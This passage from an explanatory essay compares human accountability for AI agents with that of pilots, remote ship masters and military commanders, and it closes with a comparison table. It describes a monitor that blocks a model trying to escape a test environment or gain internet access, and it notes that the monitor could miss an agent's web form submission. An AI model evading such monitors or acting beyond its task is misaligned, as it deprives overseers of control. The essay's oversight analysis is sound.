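Automatic blocking helps because it stops an action before it causes harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But it might not have caught the Philadelphia tip, since the agent was apparently meant to be on the web and submitting a form does not look like an escape.

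Asking a person to approve every action has the opposite weakness. Someone who supervises an agent that fills in 200 forms an hour has 18 seconds for each, and will probably start approving them without reading. They may also feel less responsible, like the participants in the drone experiment who had only one option. A more reasonable approach would let the agent read and draft freely, and require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a form, paying or deleting files. The supervisor would then have fewer decisions to make and more time for each, so it would be fairer to hold them accountable for a bad one.

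Agents leave detailed records, and investigators can often read each step an agent took, which is far more than they had for the driver in Katy. But if nobody reads a transcript for two months, it can help explain an incident but not prevent it.

The table compares the people who are most likely to have to answer in each field.

| Person | Power | Knowledge | Time | Training | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
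| Airline pilot | Flight controls and cut-off switches | Good, if the manufacturer discloses how the systems work | Seconds to minutes | Licence and regular simulator tests | Flight recorders and confidential reports |
| Ship's master on shore | Can override the ship while the link works | Depends on sensors and alerts | Usually minutes | Seafarer's qualifications and remote training, under a voluntary code | Detailed logs, but possibly for only 30 days |
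| Military commander | Decides whether, where and for how long to use the weapon | Depends on tests and intelligence; may not know the individual target | Often ample before launch, sometimes none afterwards | Military training, which varies by country | Often secret |
| Supervisor of AI agents | Sets the task and permissions; can block actions in advance | May learn of an action only weeks later | Ample before the task, very little per action | No common standard | Detailed transcripts, too many for people to read |
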